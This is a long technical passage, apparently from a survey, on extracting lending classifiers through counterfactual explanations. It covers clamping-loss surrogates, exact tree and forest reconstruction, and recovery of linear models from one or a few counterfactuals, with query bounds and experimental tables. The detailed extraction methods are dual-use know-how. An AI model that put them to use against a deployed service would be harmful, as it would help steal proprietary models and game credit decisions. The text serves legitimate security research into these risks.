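If every boundary point has a counterfactual within δ, this holds along the whole boundary. If both constants are 2 and δ is 0.05, the scores differ by at most 0.2, so the surrogate's scores on the target's boundary are between 0.3 and 0.7.

The bound is weaker than it may sound, because a surrogate with a very flat score could satisfy it and still have its own boundary far away. Covering the boundary also takes many queries when there are many features. The version for ReLU networks relies on the grid from the earlier query bound. With 23 features and the same constants, a guarantee of 0.2 requires cells about 0.01 wide, which makes far too many for any attacker to fill.

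The argument does imply that a target with a larger constant should be harder to copy, and the results of experiments with differently regularised targets are consistent with this. Dissanayake and Dutta estimated each constant by multiplying the maximum amounts by which each layer's weights can stretch an input, so their estimates can greatly exceed the score's real steepness. The penalties on large weights that help a lender's model generalise to new applicants also seem to make it easier to copy.

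### The clamping loss

The attacker submits applications and stores each with its decision, 0 or 1. After each refusal, the attacker requests a counterfactual and stores it with the label 0.5. A surrogate network then trains on everything, with the loss

$$L_k(\tilde m(x),y)=\mathbf 1[y=0.5,\ \tilde m(x)\le k]\,\{L(\tilde m(x),k)-h(k)\}+\mathbf 1[y\ne0.5]\,L(\tilde m(x),y).$$

Here L is the usual cross-entropy loss,

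$$L(p,y)=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

The second term applies this usual loss to the attacker's own queries. The first term applies only to counterfactuals that the surrogate scores at k or below. Subtracting h(k), which equals L(k, k), makes the penalty start from zero at k instead of jumping. Dissanayake and Dutta normally set k to 0.5. Setting it to 1 gives the 2020 attack, since every counterfactual then counts as a full approval.

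The table shows the loss for one counterfactual under three treatments. The middle column shows the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the label 0.5, minus its minimum of 0.693.

| Surrogate's score for the counterfactual | Label 1 | Plain label 0.5 | Clamping, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 |

At a score of 0.8, the first two treatments happen to give the same loss, but label 1 pushes the score up towards 1 and the plain label pushes it down towards 0.5. Clamping doesn't push the score either way, because the counterfactual may lie well inside the approved region.

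The example of the lender who approves savings of 0.70 or more shows where the boundary ends up. The attacker has a refusal at 0.20, an approval at 0.95 and one counterfactual, and trains a logistic surrogate of steepness 20 on these three points.

| Treatment of the counterfactual | Surrogate's boundary, counterfactual at 0.72 | Surrogate's boundary, counterfactual at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
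| Plain label 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Clamping, k = 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.575 |

The plain label works well if the counterfactual is close to the boundary and badly if it overshoots. Clamping is a compromise that takes effect only when the boundary would otherwise move past the counterfactual. In this example, the counterfactual already scores above 0.5, so it has no effect and the boundary settles midway between the refusal and the approval. If the attacker also had a refusal at 0.60, the midpoint would be 0.775, and a clamped counterfactual at 0.72 would pull the boundary back to about 0.73.

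The Lipschitz argument requires the surrogate's and target's scores to be equal at each counterfactual, but the loss only requires the surrogate's score to be at least 0.5. The loss therefore stops the surrogate from confidently refusing people on the target's boundary, but only the ordinary refusals can stop it from confidently approving them.

Dissanayake and Dutta also trained surrogates with the plain label, and these did worse than the clamped ones. They suggest this is because the plain label pulls the surrogate's boundary towards counterfactuals that overshoot, as the second column of the table shows.

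### Fidelity with 400 queries

The main experiment used target networks with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and averaged the results over 100 targets for each dataset. The surrogate had either the same hidden layers or those plus another of 5 neurons. Each attack made 400 queries and received counterfactuals only for those the target rejected. The table gives average fidelity in per cent for surrogates with the same architecture as the target.

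| Data | 2020 attack, test data | Clamping, test data | 2020 attack, uniform inputs | Clamping, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91 | 94 | 84 | 91 |
| COMPAS | 92 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Default Credit | 89 | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| HELOC | 91 | 96 | 92 | 94 |

The most striking improvement is on Default Credit, where disagreement on test data falls from 11 per cent to 1. The clamped copies were also far more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 8.9 points to 0.9. Copies that gave everybody the same answer couldn't have produced these figures. Their fidelity on test data would have been roughly 50 per cent, because Dissanayake and Dutta balanced the classes in Adult and Default Credit before training, and the other two datasets were nearly balanced already.

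Gains were mostly smaller on uniform inputs, except on Adult. With the extra layer, clamping still beat the 2020 attack by 3 to 7 points on test data, but only tied with it on uniform inputs from COMPAS and Default Credit. In those two cases, clamping's results also varied much more, with standard deviations of 8.9 and 11.8 points against about 2 for the older attack, so some of the clamped copies must have been poor.

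Clamping also matched or beat the 2020 attack when the target was a random forest or a linear model trained on Adult, although the surrogate was still a neural network.

### Deeper surrogates and unusual inputs

In a larger set of runs, clamping lost more often on uniform inputs than on test data. Dissanayake and Dutta paired each of three target architectures with each of three surrogate architectures on Adult, COMPAS and HELOC, using 100 or 200 queries, for 54 comparisons on each kind of input. Clamping won 47 and lost one on test data, and won 31 and lost 12 on uniform inputs.

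Eleven of those 12 losses involved surrogates with three or four hidden layers. The worst was on COMPAS, where a four-layer surrogate trained on 100 queries had a fidelity of 94 per cent with the 2020 method and 85 per cent with clamping. This is probably because a flexible network can satisfy the clamp in many ways. Label 1 trains the network to put the area around a counterfactual on the approved side, whereas the clamp allows any score from 0.5 up. Uniform inputs often fall in areas where the attacker has no other examples. An attacker who cares about such inputs would probably do better with a small surrogate.

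### What withholding the other side is worth

Dissanayake and Dutta compared clamping with DualCFX, the version of DualCF that keeps the original query. One clamped surrogate had only one-sided counterfactuals, and another had all the data that DualCFX had, including the counterfactuals of the counterfactuals. In the table, each attack makes 200 calls to the service, so the one-sided attack starts from 200 applications and the other two from 100. Each cell shows fidelity in per cent, first on test data and then on uniform inputs.

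| Data and surrogate architecture | Clamping, one-sided | DualCFX | Clamping, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Credit, known | 98 / 95 | 99 / 95 | 99 / 97 |
| Default Credit, unknown | 96 / 94 | 98 / 92 | 98 / 93 |
| HELOC, known | 92 / 89 | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 |
| HELOC, unknown | 91 / 88 | 91 / 92 | 96 / 96 |

With the same data, the clamping loss was at least as good as DualCFX in every case. It helped most on HELOC with an unknown architecture, where DualCFX had fallen behind the 2020 attack. The loss is therefore useful even when the service explains approvals.

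Refusing to explain approvals lowers the fidelity of the attacker's copy very little on Default Credit. On HELOC, it lowers fidelity by 5 or 6 percentage points on test data and 8 or 9 on uniform inputs. These differences may be too large. In another of the paper's tables, apparently for the same networks, the HELOC copy made with only rejections explained reached 95 per cent on both kinds of input, compared with 92 and 89 here. Dissanayake and Dutta warn that exact numbers vary with the data split and the networks' starting weights. Explaining only rejections offers some protection, but it probably lowers fidelity by only a few points.

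### Counterfactuals deep inside the approved region

Clamping assumes that a counterfactual lies near the boundary, and many generators have other priorities. Dissanayake and Dutta tested six on HELOC:

- the closest counterfactual under L2, the standard choice in their other experiments;
- a sparse one, which minimises L1 distance;
- an actionable one from DiCE, with four features that the applicant can't change;
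- the nearest real applicant whom the lender accepts;
- a robust one from ROAR, a method that looks for advice that will still hold after the lender retrains the model;
- a realistic one from C-CHVAE, which uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress records and regenerate plausible ones.

The table gives fidelity in per cent with 200 queries.

| Counterfactual | 2020 attack, test data | Clamping, test data | 2020 attack, uniform inputs | Clamping, uniform inputs |
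|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest, L2 | 93 | 96 | 93 | 95 |
| Sparse, L1 | 94 | 96 | 91 | 95 |
| Actionable, DiCE | 95 | 95 | 93 | 94 |
| Nearest accepted applicant | 94 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| Robust, ROAR | 93 | 95 | 92 | 92 |
| Autoencoder, C-CHVAE | 78 | 82 | 85 | 78 |

The choice of generator matters surprisingly little for the first five, but C-CHVAE's counterfactuals produced poor copies with either method. On uniform inputs, clamping did worse than the 2020 attack, and doubling the queries from 100 to 200 reduced the clamped copy's fidelity from 89 to 78 per cent. Extra examples don't help if they are all misleading in the same way. With ROAR and only 100 queries, clamping also had lower fidelity than the 2020 attack on uniform inputs, at 85 per cent against 87.

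Clamping can become a disadvantage when counterfactuals overshoot the boundary, as in the savings lender example. Suppose the attacker has a refusal at 0.65, a counterfactual at 0.90 and an approval at 0.98. A surrogate that treats the counterfactual as an approval puts its boundary at about 0.77. A clamped surrogate ignores the counterfactual, even though it is a valid example of an approved applicant, and puts the boundary at 0.815, farther from the true 0.70.

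Zhao and colleagues also found that target models often score counterfactuals well above 0.5. They attribute this to constraints, such as features that the applicant can't change. Constraints can't fully explain the high scores, because if the other features vary continuously, the closest permitted counterfactual still lies on the boundary. The overshoot could also come from features that only take whole numbers, a deliberate safety margin or a search that stops early.

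### Lower fidelity in a later test

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested clamping against their own method, RECAST. They gave each attack 100 refused and 100 approved applicants, with counterfactuals for the refusals. Against neural networks, clamping reached a fidelity of 84 per cent on Adult, 77 on COMPAS and 64 on HELOC. The HELOC result is much lower than those of Dissanayake and Dutta, who had reported averages of at least 89 per cent on test data with only 100 queries in total and the closest counterfactuals under L2. They had used only ten of HELOC's 23 features, which may explain part of the difference, and the counterfactual generators also differed.

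The 2020 attack did even worse in this test, scoring 42 per cent on COMPAS and 43 per cent on HELOC. Approving everyone or refusing everyone, whichever did better, would have scored at least 50 per cent, so beating the 2020 attack here is weak evidence for clamping. Against a logistic regression trained on Adult, clamping scored 82 per cent and the 2020 attack scored 91 per cent.

RECAST represents the refused applicants with one cloud of points and the approved ones with another, pulls both partly towards the counterfactuals, and classifies a new applicant by the nearer cloud. It does this without training a network. Against neural-network targets on Adult, its fidelity stayed between 91 and 92 per cent for all five generators that Zhao and colleagues tried, while the fidelity of clamping ranged from 74 per cent with ROAR to 90 with DiCE. The 2020 attack ranged from 36 per cent to 93 with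 DiCE, the highest result of any method. The figures for clamping are uncertain, because two tables that seem to describe the same test on Adult give 84 and 89 per cent.

An earlier version of the method kept the 0.5 label for counterfactuals. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes*, reported that this version beat clamping by 2 to 6 points with 300 to 500 queries. But in all eight of the paper's baseline results, fidelity falls by exactly 2 points and the spread grows by exactly 0.3 for every 100 fewer queries. Separate experiments seldom produce such regular numbers, so the 2026 comparison is the better guide.

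### Clamping a small language model to a large one

Dutta's group has since used the same idea for distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The developer usually owns the teacher or has permission to use it, so this isn't an attack, but the technical problem of copying a boundary from few examples is similar.

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) applied counterfactuals to text classifiers in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*. GPT-4o changes as little as possible in a film review such as "I loved the movie" to produce one that should reverse the teacher's verdict, such as "I hated the movie". The developer checks that the teacher's answer flips, then trains the student on both sentences in the same batch. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its decisions, so it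 is trained to match the teacher's actual score at each counterfactual instead of only reaching 0.5. This follows the Lipschitz argument more closely than the 2024 loss did.

Hamman and colleagues also proved a bound on the distance between the two boundaries, which the Lipschitz argument doesn't provide. The bound assumes that student and teacher agree on both members of every pair, that the members are at most α apart, and that every point of either boundary is within ε of a place where a pair crosses it. Every point of one boundary is then within α + ε of the other. For example, if α is 0.05 and ε is 0.10, the boundaries are within 0.15 of each other.

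In the experiments, one student trained on equal numbers of originals and their counterfactuals, while the ordinary student trained on the same total number of examples, all originals. With eight training examples from IMDB film reviews, counterfactuals raised the accuracy of standard distillation from 71.4 to 83.5 per cent. With 512, the ordinary student was slightly ahead, at 91.7 per cent against 91.3. The gains also shrank considerably when the student couldn't see the teacher's probabilities. A recourse API that returns only decisions and counterfactuals doesn't provide those probabilities, so someone using one to copy a lender's model shouldn't expect the full benefit.

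Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, extended the method to models that answer questions about a passage. Here a counterfactual is a lightly edited passage that supports a different answer, for instance with one date replaced by another. Training on pairs of original and edited passages raised the overlap between the student's and teacher's answers from 68.5 to 71.5 on a 100-point scale, averaged over five datasets and several training sizes. But the ordinary student in this comparison trained only on the questions about which the teacher was least certain, and Kehelella and Dutta found that such questions make distillation worse. A student trained on randomly chosen questions would have been a fairer baseline.

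## 2025: Exact reconstruction of decision trees and random forests

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed value, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces. An attacker who finds every piece can copy the tree exactly, whereas a finite number of tangent planes can only approximate a smoothly curved boundary. In 2025, Khouna and colleagues published the Tree Reconstruction Attack, which uses counterfactuals to find all the pieces.

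### Boundaries made of steps

Suppose a lender scales debt and savings from 0 to 1 and approves applicants with savings above 0.4 and debt of at most 0.7. A tree needs two splits for this rule. The lender refuses someone with savings of 0.400 and approves someone with 0.401, so the score jumps at the boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta's Lipschitz argument doesn't apply to this jump, because it requires a limit on how fast the score can change. Their polytope theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires a convex approved region without corners. This lender's region has corners, and other trees approve people in several separate boxes, which together aren't convex.

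Corners can also mislead an attacker who relies on tangent planes. For an applicant with debt of 0.8 and savings of 0.3, the closest counterfactual is the corner at (0.7, 0.4). The line through that corner at right angles to the change from applicant to counterfactual is diagonal, but the lender's boundary has no diagonal parts.

According to *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026), tree ensembles are widely used for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan records), and counterfactuals are especially appealing in regulated fields such as credit scoring. An ensemble combines many trees, which vote in a random forest and have their scores added together in gradient boosting. Either way, the boundary still consists of steps, so a single large enough tree can make the same decisions as the whole ensemble. An attacker can therefore copy a forest without knowing how many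 trees it contains.

### Cutting the input space into boxes

The attacker keeps a list of regions to examine, which at first contains only the whole input space, and repeats these steps until the list is empty:

1. Take a region from the list and submit its centre.
2. Ask for the closest counterfactual inside that region.
3. If there is one, cut the region at the new value of each feature that changed, and add the pieces to the list.
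4. If there is none, give the whole region the decision that its centre received.

Khouna and colleagues illustrate this with two features and splits at 0.4 and 0.7, the values used for the lender above. If the tree has no other splits, the attack takes five queries.

| Query | Debt in the region | Savings in the region | Centre (debt, savings) | Decision | Closest counterfactual in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
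| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | Approve | (0.5, 0.4) |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | above 0.4 | (0.5, 0.7) | Approve | (0.7, 0.7) |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | up to 0.4 | (0.5, 0.2) | Refuse | none |
| 4 | up to 0.7 | above 0.4 | (0.35, 0.7) | Approve | none |
| 5 | above 0.7 | above 0.4 | (0.85, 0.7) | Refuse | none |

The answer to query 1 changes only savings, so the attacker cuts the square at savings of 0.4. Query 2 adds a cut at debt of 0.7, and the other three queries add none.

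Each cut falls on a real split of the target, because a tree's closest counterfactual lies on the edge of the nearest box with the opposite decision.

The attacker names a region to avoid finding known splits again. In query 3, the closest approved applicant to (0.5, 0.2) has savings just above 0.4, so an unrestricted search would only reveal a split the attacker already knows. Because the query only searches savings of 0.4 or less, the attacker learns that nobody in that region gets approved.

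### Exact at the end, usable before that

The attack ends only when no remaining region contains a counterfactual. Together these regions cover the whole input space, so the copy is functionally equivalent to the target, meaning that the two agree on every possible input. The attack always ends because the target has finitely many split values and the attacker never cuts the same region twice at the same value. The copy may order its splits differently from the target, but no query could reveal the difference.

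An attacker who runs out of queries still has a working copy, because after each cut the attacker provisionally assigns the query's decision to the piece that contains the query and the counterfactual's decision to the other piece. After query 1, the copy of the example lender approves everybody with savings above 0.4. It is wrong only about those who also have debt above 0.7, so its fidelity on uniform inputs is 82 per cent. After query 2, the copy matches the lender exactly, and the attacker uses the last three queries to confirm this.

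The order in which the attacker takes regions from the list affects how quickly fidelity rises, but not the total number of queries. Khouna and colleagues take the oldest region first, which spreads the early queries across the input space.

### The most queries the attack can take

Let the target have s₁ different split values on the first feature, s₂ on the next and so on. Cutting the whole input space at all of them would produce (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)… boxes, and the attack can't produce more than that. Every query either makes a cut or confirms a finished box. It takes at least one fewer cut than there are boxes, and never more, so the total is at most

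$$2\prod_{i}(s_i+1)-1.$$

Khouna and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of queries grows in proportion to this product. A target that alternates between approval and refusal like a chessboard requires the maximum number. With five splits on each of two features, such a target has 36 squares and takes 71 queries to reconstruct.

The product grows quickly with the number of features. A target with one split on each of 23 features could in principle need 16.8 million queries. However, that target would need separate leaves for millions of combinations of features, and a tree that a lender trained on tens of thousands of records can't have that many.

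### Comparison with a verifier who knows the tree

An attack may need many queries because it is inefficient or because the target is complicated. To separate the two, Khouna and colleagues use competitive analysis, a method for studying problems in which information arrives gradually, such as mapping an unfamiliar house with a robot. It compares a method's performance with that of someone who knew everything in advance. Here, they compare the attack with a verifier who already knows the tree and only has to prove, through queries, that it is the right one. The competitive ratio is the attack's number of queries divided by the verifier's, for the target where the result is largest.

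With n split values in total, the paper gives the verifier at least 2n + 1 queries, one to find each split and one to confirm each of n + 1 leaves. The ratio is then

$$\frac{2\prod_i(s_i+1)-1}{2n+1}.$$

In conference slides from October 2025, Khouna and colleagues divide by n + 1 instead. That seems right, because a verifier who already knows where the splits are needs only one query in each leaf, confined to that leaf.

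| Target | Most queries for the attack | Ratio, dividing by 2n + 1 | Ratio, dividing by n + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 splits, 5 on each of 2 features | 71 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| 20 splits, 4 on each of 5 features | 6,249 | 152 | 298 |

The chessboard isn't the target with the worst ratio, since the verifier also has to check all 36 squares. The ratio is highest for a simple tree that the attacker happens to cut in an unhelpful order. Imagine a tree that first divides applicants into six bands by savings and then, in only one of those bands, splits five times on debt. It has 11 leaves. If the attacker's queries find the debt splits first, the attacker cuts all the bands at those values and gets six strips. Each strip still contains the five savings splits, which the attacker has to find again every time. That makes 5 queries for debt, 30 for savings and 36 to confirm the boxes. (This example needs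 three possible decisions. With only approvals and refusals, some neighbouring boxes merge and the total falls to 65.)

Khouna and colleagues also proved that no other divide-and-conquer method that cuts regions only where counterfactuals indicate has a better ratio. Submitting a corner or a random point instead of the centre doesn't help, because wherever the query lands, someone designing the hardest possible tree can put the least useful split closest to it, so that both pieces still contain all the splits on the other features.

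The proof doesn't rule out methods that use fewer queries by guessing. In the example with six strips, an attacker who had found the savings splits in one strip could try the same values in the other five and query only to confirm them. That would take 46 queries instead of 71. Guessing can't cut the number of queries by much more than half on such a target, because the attacker must still confirm each box.

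A high ratio doesn't necessarily protect the lender either. Google charged 50 cents per 1,000 queries in 2016, and at that price 6,249 queries would cost about three dollars, although a service might well charge more for counterfactuals.

### Tests on trees and forests

Khouna and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, Default Credit, German Credit and Student Performance. (They mention six but name only these.) After preparation, the datasets had between 5 features (COMPAS) and 43 (Student Performance). For each dataset they trained 40 trees, with a maximum depth from 4 to 10 or no limit, and pruned them to prevent overfitting. OCEAN, the exact solver, supplied the counterfactuals.

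The Tree Reconstruction Attack was compared with path finding, which uses leaf identifiers, and with the 2020 attack and DualCF. The last two were limited to 50 queries per node of the target tree. On all five datasets, the Tree Reconstruction Attack had the highest fidelity, measured on 3,000 uniformly random inputs, at any given number of queries.

Path finding also produces exact copies, up to a small error in each split value, but it usually needed orders of magnitude more queries. Much of this gap arises because path finding has to search for each split value, while an exact counterfactual gives it at once. Khouna and colleagues set path finding to locate each split to within 0.00001, which takes about 17 halvings if the feature runs from 0 to 1. The gap was smaller for large trees trained on Adult and Student Performance, the datasets with the most features. The worst-case bound would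 suggest difficulty here, since the attacker has more chances to cut in an unhelpful order.

The results for random forests are more surprising. The table gives averages over five forests of each size, all trained on COMPAS.

| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 7,317 | 95 |
| 100 | 18,369 | 130 |

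The largest forests had 38 times as many nodes as the smallest but took less than twice as many queries to reconstruct. Across all the forests, Khouna and colleagues estimate that the number of queries grows as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so doubling the nodes increases the queries by about 30 per cent.

The attack needs few queries because most of a forest's nodes have no effect on where the final decision changes. Since about half the queries confirm boxes, 130 queries imply a copy with roughly 65 boxes. A tree with about 65 leaves could therefore reproduce the decisions of a forest with more than 18,000 nodes. An attacker has to find only those boxes, however many trees the lender trained.

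COMPAS is an easy test because its five features limit how complicated the decision boundary can be. Khouna and colleagues report no results for forests trained on the datasets with more features, so their results don't show whether a lender's forest with 20 or 40 features could also be extracted with about a hundred queries.

The comparison with the older attacks on forests is also less informative than it seems. Both attacks had near-perfect fidelity after their fixed 3,000 queries but may have reached it much earlier. However, neither provided a way to check whether a copy that looked perfect really was.

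### Approximate answers and trained surrogates

Khouna and colleagues tested the 2020 attack and DualCF with counterfactuals from both DiCE and OCEAN, to see how much exactness mattered and to make the comparisons fair. In most comparisons, DiCE's approximate counterfactuals produced the better surrogates.

The lender example suggests why. The applicant at (0.5, 0.5) is approved, and the closest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). A standard tree-learning program trained on these two points puts the split midway between them, at savings of 0.45. Because the counterfactual is the closest one, no applicant nearer to the original would be refused, which would put the split at 0.40, but standard training doesn't use this information. Khouna and colleagues conclude that optimal counterfactuals help only an attack designed to use their optimality.

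Exact answers are also less varied. For approved applicants, they all lie along two edges of the approved box, where savings are 0.4 or debt is 0.7. DiCE's answers can fall anywhere in the refused region, so the surrogate gets examples from places where exact answers never fall.

Against the COMPAS forests, however, DualCF did slightly better with OCEAN's answers than with DiCE's, reaching 100 per cent fidelity on test data. Variety probably matters most when examples are scarce.

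Knowing the target's model type helped the attacker more clearly. Tree and forest surrogates copied tree and forest targets better than neural networks did, because they have the same kind of decision boundary. Knowing the target's exact settings, such as its maximum depth, didn't help and sometimes slowed the attack.

### Would a real service answer these queries?

Magara and colleagues call the attack "theoretically elegant" but object that deployed services rarely search for counterfactuals within a box the attacker chooses. This is a serious objection to the guarantee of an exact copy.

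Without the box, an exact L2 answer shows only that everybody within a certain distance of the query gets the same decision. For the example lender, a query at (0.35, 0.7) would establish the decision for a disc covering 67 per cent of the approved region, while the confined query established it for the whole region. More discs would cover most of the remaining space but never the corners. The problem is far worse with ten features, because the largest ball that fits inside a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.25 per cent of it.

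Some recourse tools let applicants set limits on the changes suggested, since they can't change their age and may be able to save only so much. The method in *Counterfactual Maps*, for instance, lets each user rule out changes to particular features. A service that accepted an upper and lower limit for every feature would offer the box the attack needs, but it would also have to search reliably within those limits. Khouna and colleagues found that DiCE often failed to return a valid counterfactual when they confined it to a region.

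The attacker also needs counterfactuals for approvals. Three of the five queries in the example had approved centres, and a lender who explains only refusals would not have returned counterfactuals for those three.

Exact answers can be quick to compute, so the need for them is less of an obstacle than it looks. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna and colleagues convert a forest into labelled boxes once, then search an index of them for each applicant. With forests of 100 trees, each five levels deep, an exact answer took from a few milliseconds on recidivism data to a few tens of milliseconds on medical data. General-purpose solvers have also become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware, according to Vidal and Ferry (2026) in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Lenders have good reason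 to adopt exact methods, since an applicant who follows an approximate answer may do more than necessary.

The attack doesn't require the closest counterfactual overall, as long as the answer lies on the boundary and the values it changes are real split values. Khouna and colleagues replaced OCEAN with a simple search that looked for any record in the region with the opposite decision, tried up to 1,000 random points if there was none, and then moved the result towards the query until it reached the boundary. Copying the COMPAS forests took almost the same number of queries as before, and every copy was still perfect. On Adult, some copies of trees were not quite perfect because the search missed some counterfactuals.

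Khouna and colleagues suggest that attackers could use label queries to refine a service's rough answers in this way. But the reported totals count each search as one query, however many decisions it uses. An attacker who had to run the whole search with label queries would use 1,000 of them on each box that contained no counterfactual, or about 65,000 for the largest COMPAS forests. Even then, 1,000 random points would have a 37 per cent chance of missing a pocket that filled 0.1 per cent of a region.

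Monotone models, in which raising a given feature can only move the decision in one direction, are much more exposed. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find a closest counterfactual for such a model using only label queries. The number of queries grows logarithmically with the number of features but exponentially with the distance to the counterfactual.

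An attacker who wants to copy a monotone tree can use an even simpler test. If the least and most favourable corners of a box get the same decision, so does every point in between, so two label queries confirm the whole box. If the corners get different decisions, the attacker can move from one corner to the other by changing one feature at a time, as Lowd and Meek did, and bisect on the feature that flips the decision to find a split value at which to cut the box. The lender in the example is monotone, because more savings and less debt can only help. Fewer than 50 label queries, and no counterfactuals, would locate both of its splits to within 0.00001 and confirm all three boxes.

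## 2026: Exact recovery of linear scoring models

A linear model is even easier to copy than a monotone tree because its boundary is a single flat surface. In 2026, Otto and colleagues found that an attacker can recover such a model completely from one exact counterfactual under L2 distance, but needs about as many as the model has features under L1 or L-infinity.

### Linear models in lending

Linear models are still widely used in credit scoring. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) says that logistic regression and related models dominate among those banks use to estimate the probability of default, mainly because people can see how they work. It also reports that 54 per cent of European banks were using AI to assess creditworthiness in November 2024, so many banks presumably use both AI and linear models. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies technology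 in lending, says that established underwriting models typically use logistic regression or linear classification.

Regulation is part of the reason lenders still use linear models. US lenders must give specific and accurate reasons when they refuse credit, and in a linear model each feature's contribution is its weight times its value. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) adds that uncertainty about what regulators expect has affected the adoption of machine learning, particularly at smaller and mid-sized banks. Lenders have a reason to switch, though, because more complex models raised approvals by as much as 4 per cent in FinRegLab's simulations.

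Otto and colleagues also cite the 2011 American guidance on model risk as favouring simple models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance in April with an approach tailored to each bank's size and risks. It is too early to say whether banks will use fewer linear models as a result.

### Circles, diamonds and squares

With two features, the ball that grows around a refused applicant until it touches the boundary is a circle under L2, a diamond under L1, and a square under L-infinity.

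A circle has only one tangent at each point, so an attacker who knows where the circle touched the boundary also knows the boundary's slope. A diamond or a square usually touches at a corner, and many lines can pass through a corner without entering the shape.

Otto and colleagues express this with the gradient of the distance. If the distance is a differentiable norm, an exact counterfactual c for an applicant x satisfies

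$$\lambda a=\nabla\lVert c-x\rVert,\qquad b=a\cdot c,$$

where a holds the weights, b is the threshold and λ is some nonzero number. Under L2, the gradient is the change divided by its length, which is why a single answer was enough to recover the toy lender's rule, 3·income + 4·savings ≥ 5. The applicant's refusal tells the attacker which side of the line the lender approves.

Yadav and colleagues used the same fact in 2022 for their auditor. They said the auditor learns the model only partially, because the answer gives the weights only up to scale. But scale doesn't affect any decision, and the counterfactual supplies the threshold, so their auditor had a complete copy of the model.

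The theorem covers every differentiable norm if the attacker knows which one the service uses. Many services divide each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies. If incomes vary twice as much as savings, the toy lender's L2 answer becomes (0.877, 0.592), which changes income three times as much as savings even though savings has the larger weight. An attacker who knows how much each feature varies can correct for this and recover the true income-to-savings weight ratio of 3 to 4, while one who assumes plain L2 gets 3 to 1.

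According to FinRegLab, lenders sort applicants into tiers by their probability of default and generally charge the riskier tiers more. If the score is linear, the boundaries between tiers are parallel, so the weights recovered from one L2 answer are enough to rank every possible applicant, and the attacker needs only one more boundary point for each further tier. The probabilities remain unknown, because a logistic model with a steeper curve would give the same decisions and counterfactuals.

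### One answer for each feature

Under L1, the toy lender answers (0.6, 0.5) with (0.6, 0.8). The attacker learns one boundary point and that no feature has a larger absolute weight than savings. If savings has a weight of 1, income could have any weight from −1 to 1.

Under L-infinity, the answer is (0.771, 0.671). Both features rise by the same amount, which shows that neither weight is negative but does not reveal their ratio. With 23 features, one such answer would give the sign of every weight, so a dishonest applicant would know whether to overstate or understate each entry.

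Counterfactual answers reveal more when some weights are tied or zero. If an L1 answer changes two features, their weights must be equal in magnitude, since otherwise the whole change would have gone into the feature with the larger weight. If an L-infinity answer moves one feature less than the others, that feature has zero weight.

Otherwise the attacker needs another answer. Under L1, an applicant at (0.8, 0.5) gets the answer (0.8, 0.65), and the line through this answer and the first one is the lender's rule.

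The service moves all refused applicants in the same direction, so two who differ only along that direction receive the same counterfactual. Someone at (0.6, 0.3), for example, would have received (0.6, 0.8) again. The second applicant must therefore also differ from the first in another direction. To ensure this, Otto and colleagues use the first query to find the direction in which the service moves applicants. They then construct p further queries, where p is the number of features, so that the answers are certain to be independent. This takes p + 1 counterfactuals in total, unless the first query lies exactly on the boundary.

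Vidal and Ferry write that p + 1 queries are required, but the theorem shows only that they are enough. An attacker can in fact manage with p, because the first answer is already a boundary point. Under L1, the attacker keeps it and then alters each of the other p − 1 features of the first applicant in turn, which is how the toy lender's rule came out after two queries. Fewer than p won't do if each answer changes a single feature, since each then supplies one equation and there are p unknown numbers. Otto and colleagues' own two-feature example also ends after two queries. (Its boundary is 2x₁ − x₂ = 3, and the answers (2, 1) and (1, −1) give weights in the ratio 2 to −1. The paper prints both weights as positive, which is a slip.)

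Otto and colleagues correctly conclude that L1 and L-infinity protect a linear model better than L2 does, but the difference is small. For a lender whose model has 23 features, using L1 or L-infinity instead of L2 raises the number of counterfactuals an attacker needs from one to 23, and someone who can submit one invented application can usually submit 23.

### What a few answers settle about everyone else

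An attacker who collects letters from real applicants may have too few to recover the weights. Otto and colleagues study what the attacker can still deduce from those letters about how the lender would treat people who never applied. They call the people the lender is certain to approve the "yes" region and the people it is certain to refuse the "no" region.

Even plain decisions settle a good deal, because a straight line can cross a linear boundary only once. If the attacker draws a line from an approved applicant to a refused one and continues past the refused one, everybody further along is also refused. In symbols, the lender must refuse x if

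$$x=n+t\,(n-y),\qquad t\ge 0,$$

where n is a weighted average of refused applicants and y is a weighted average of approved ones. Exchanging the two groups gives the "yes" region.

Suppose the toy lender has approved (0.8, 0.9) and refused (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.3). The lender must then refuse everyone who, seen from the approved applicant, is behind the line segment joining the two refused applicants. This region covers 19 per cent of the square and includes (0.7, 0.3), who isn't on the segment itself.

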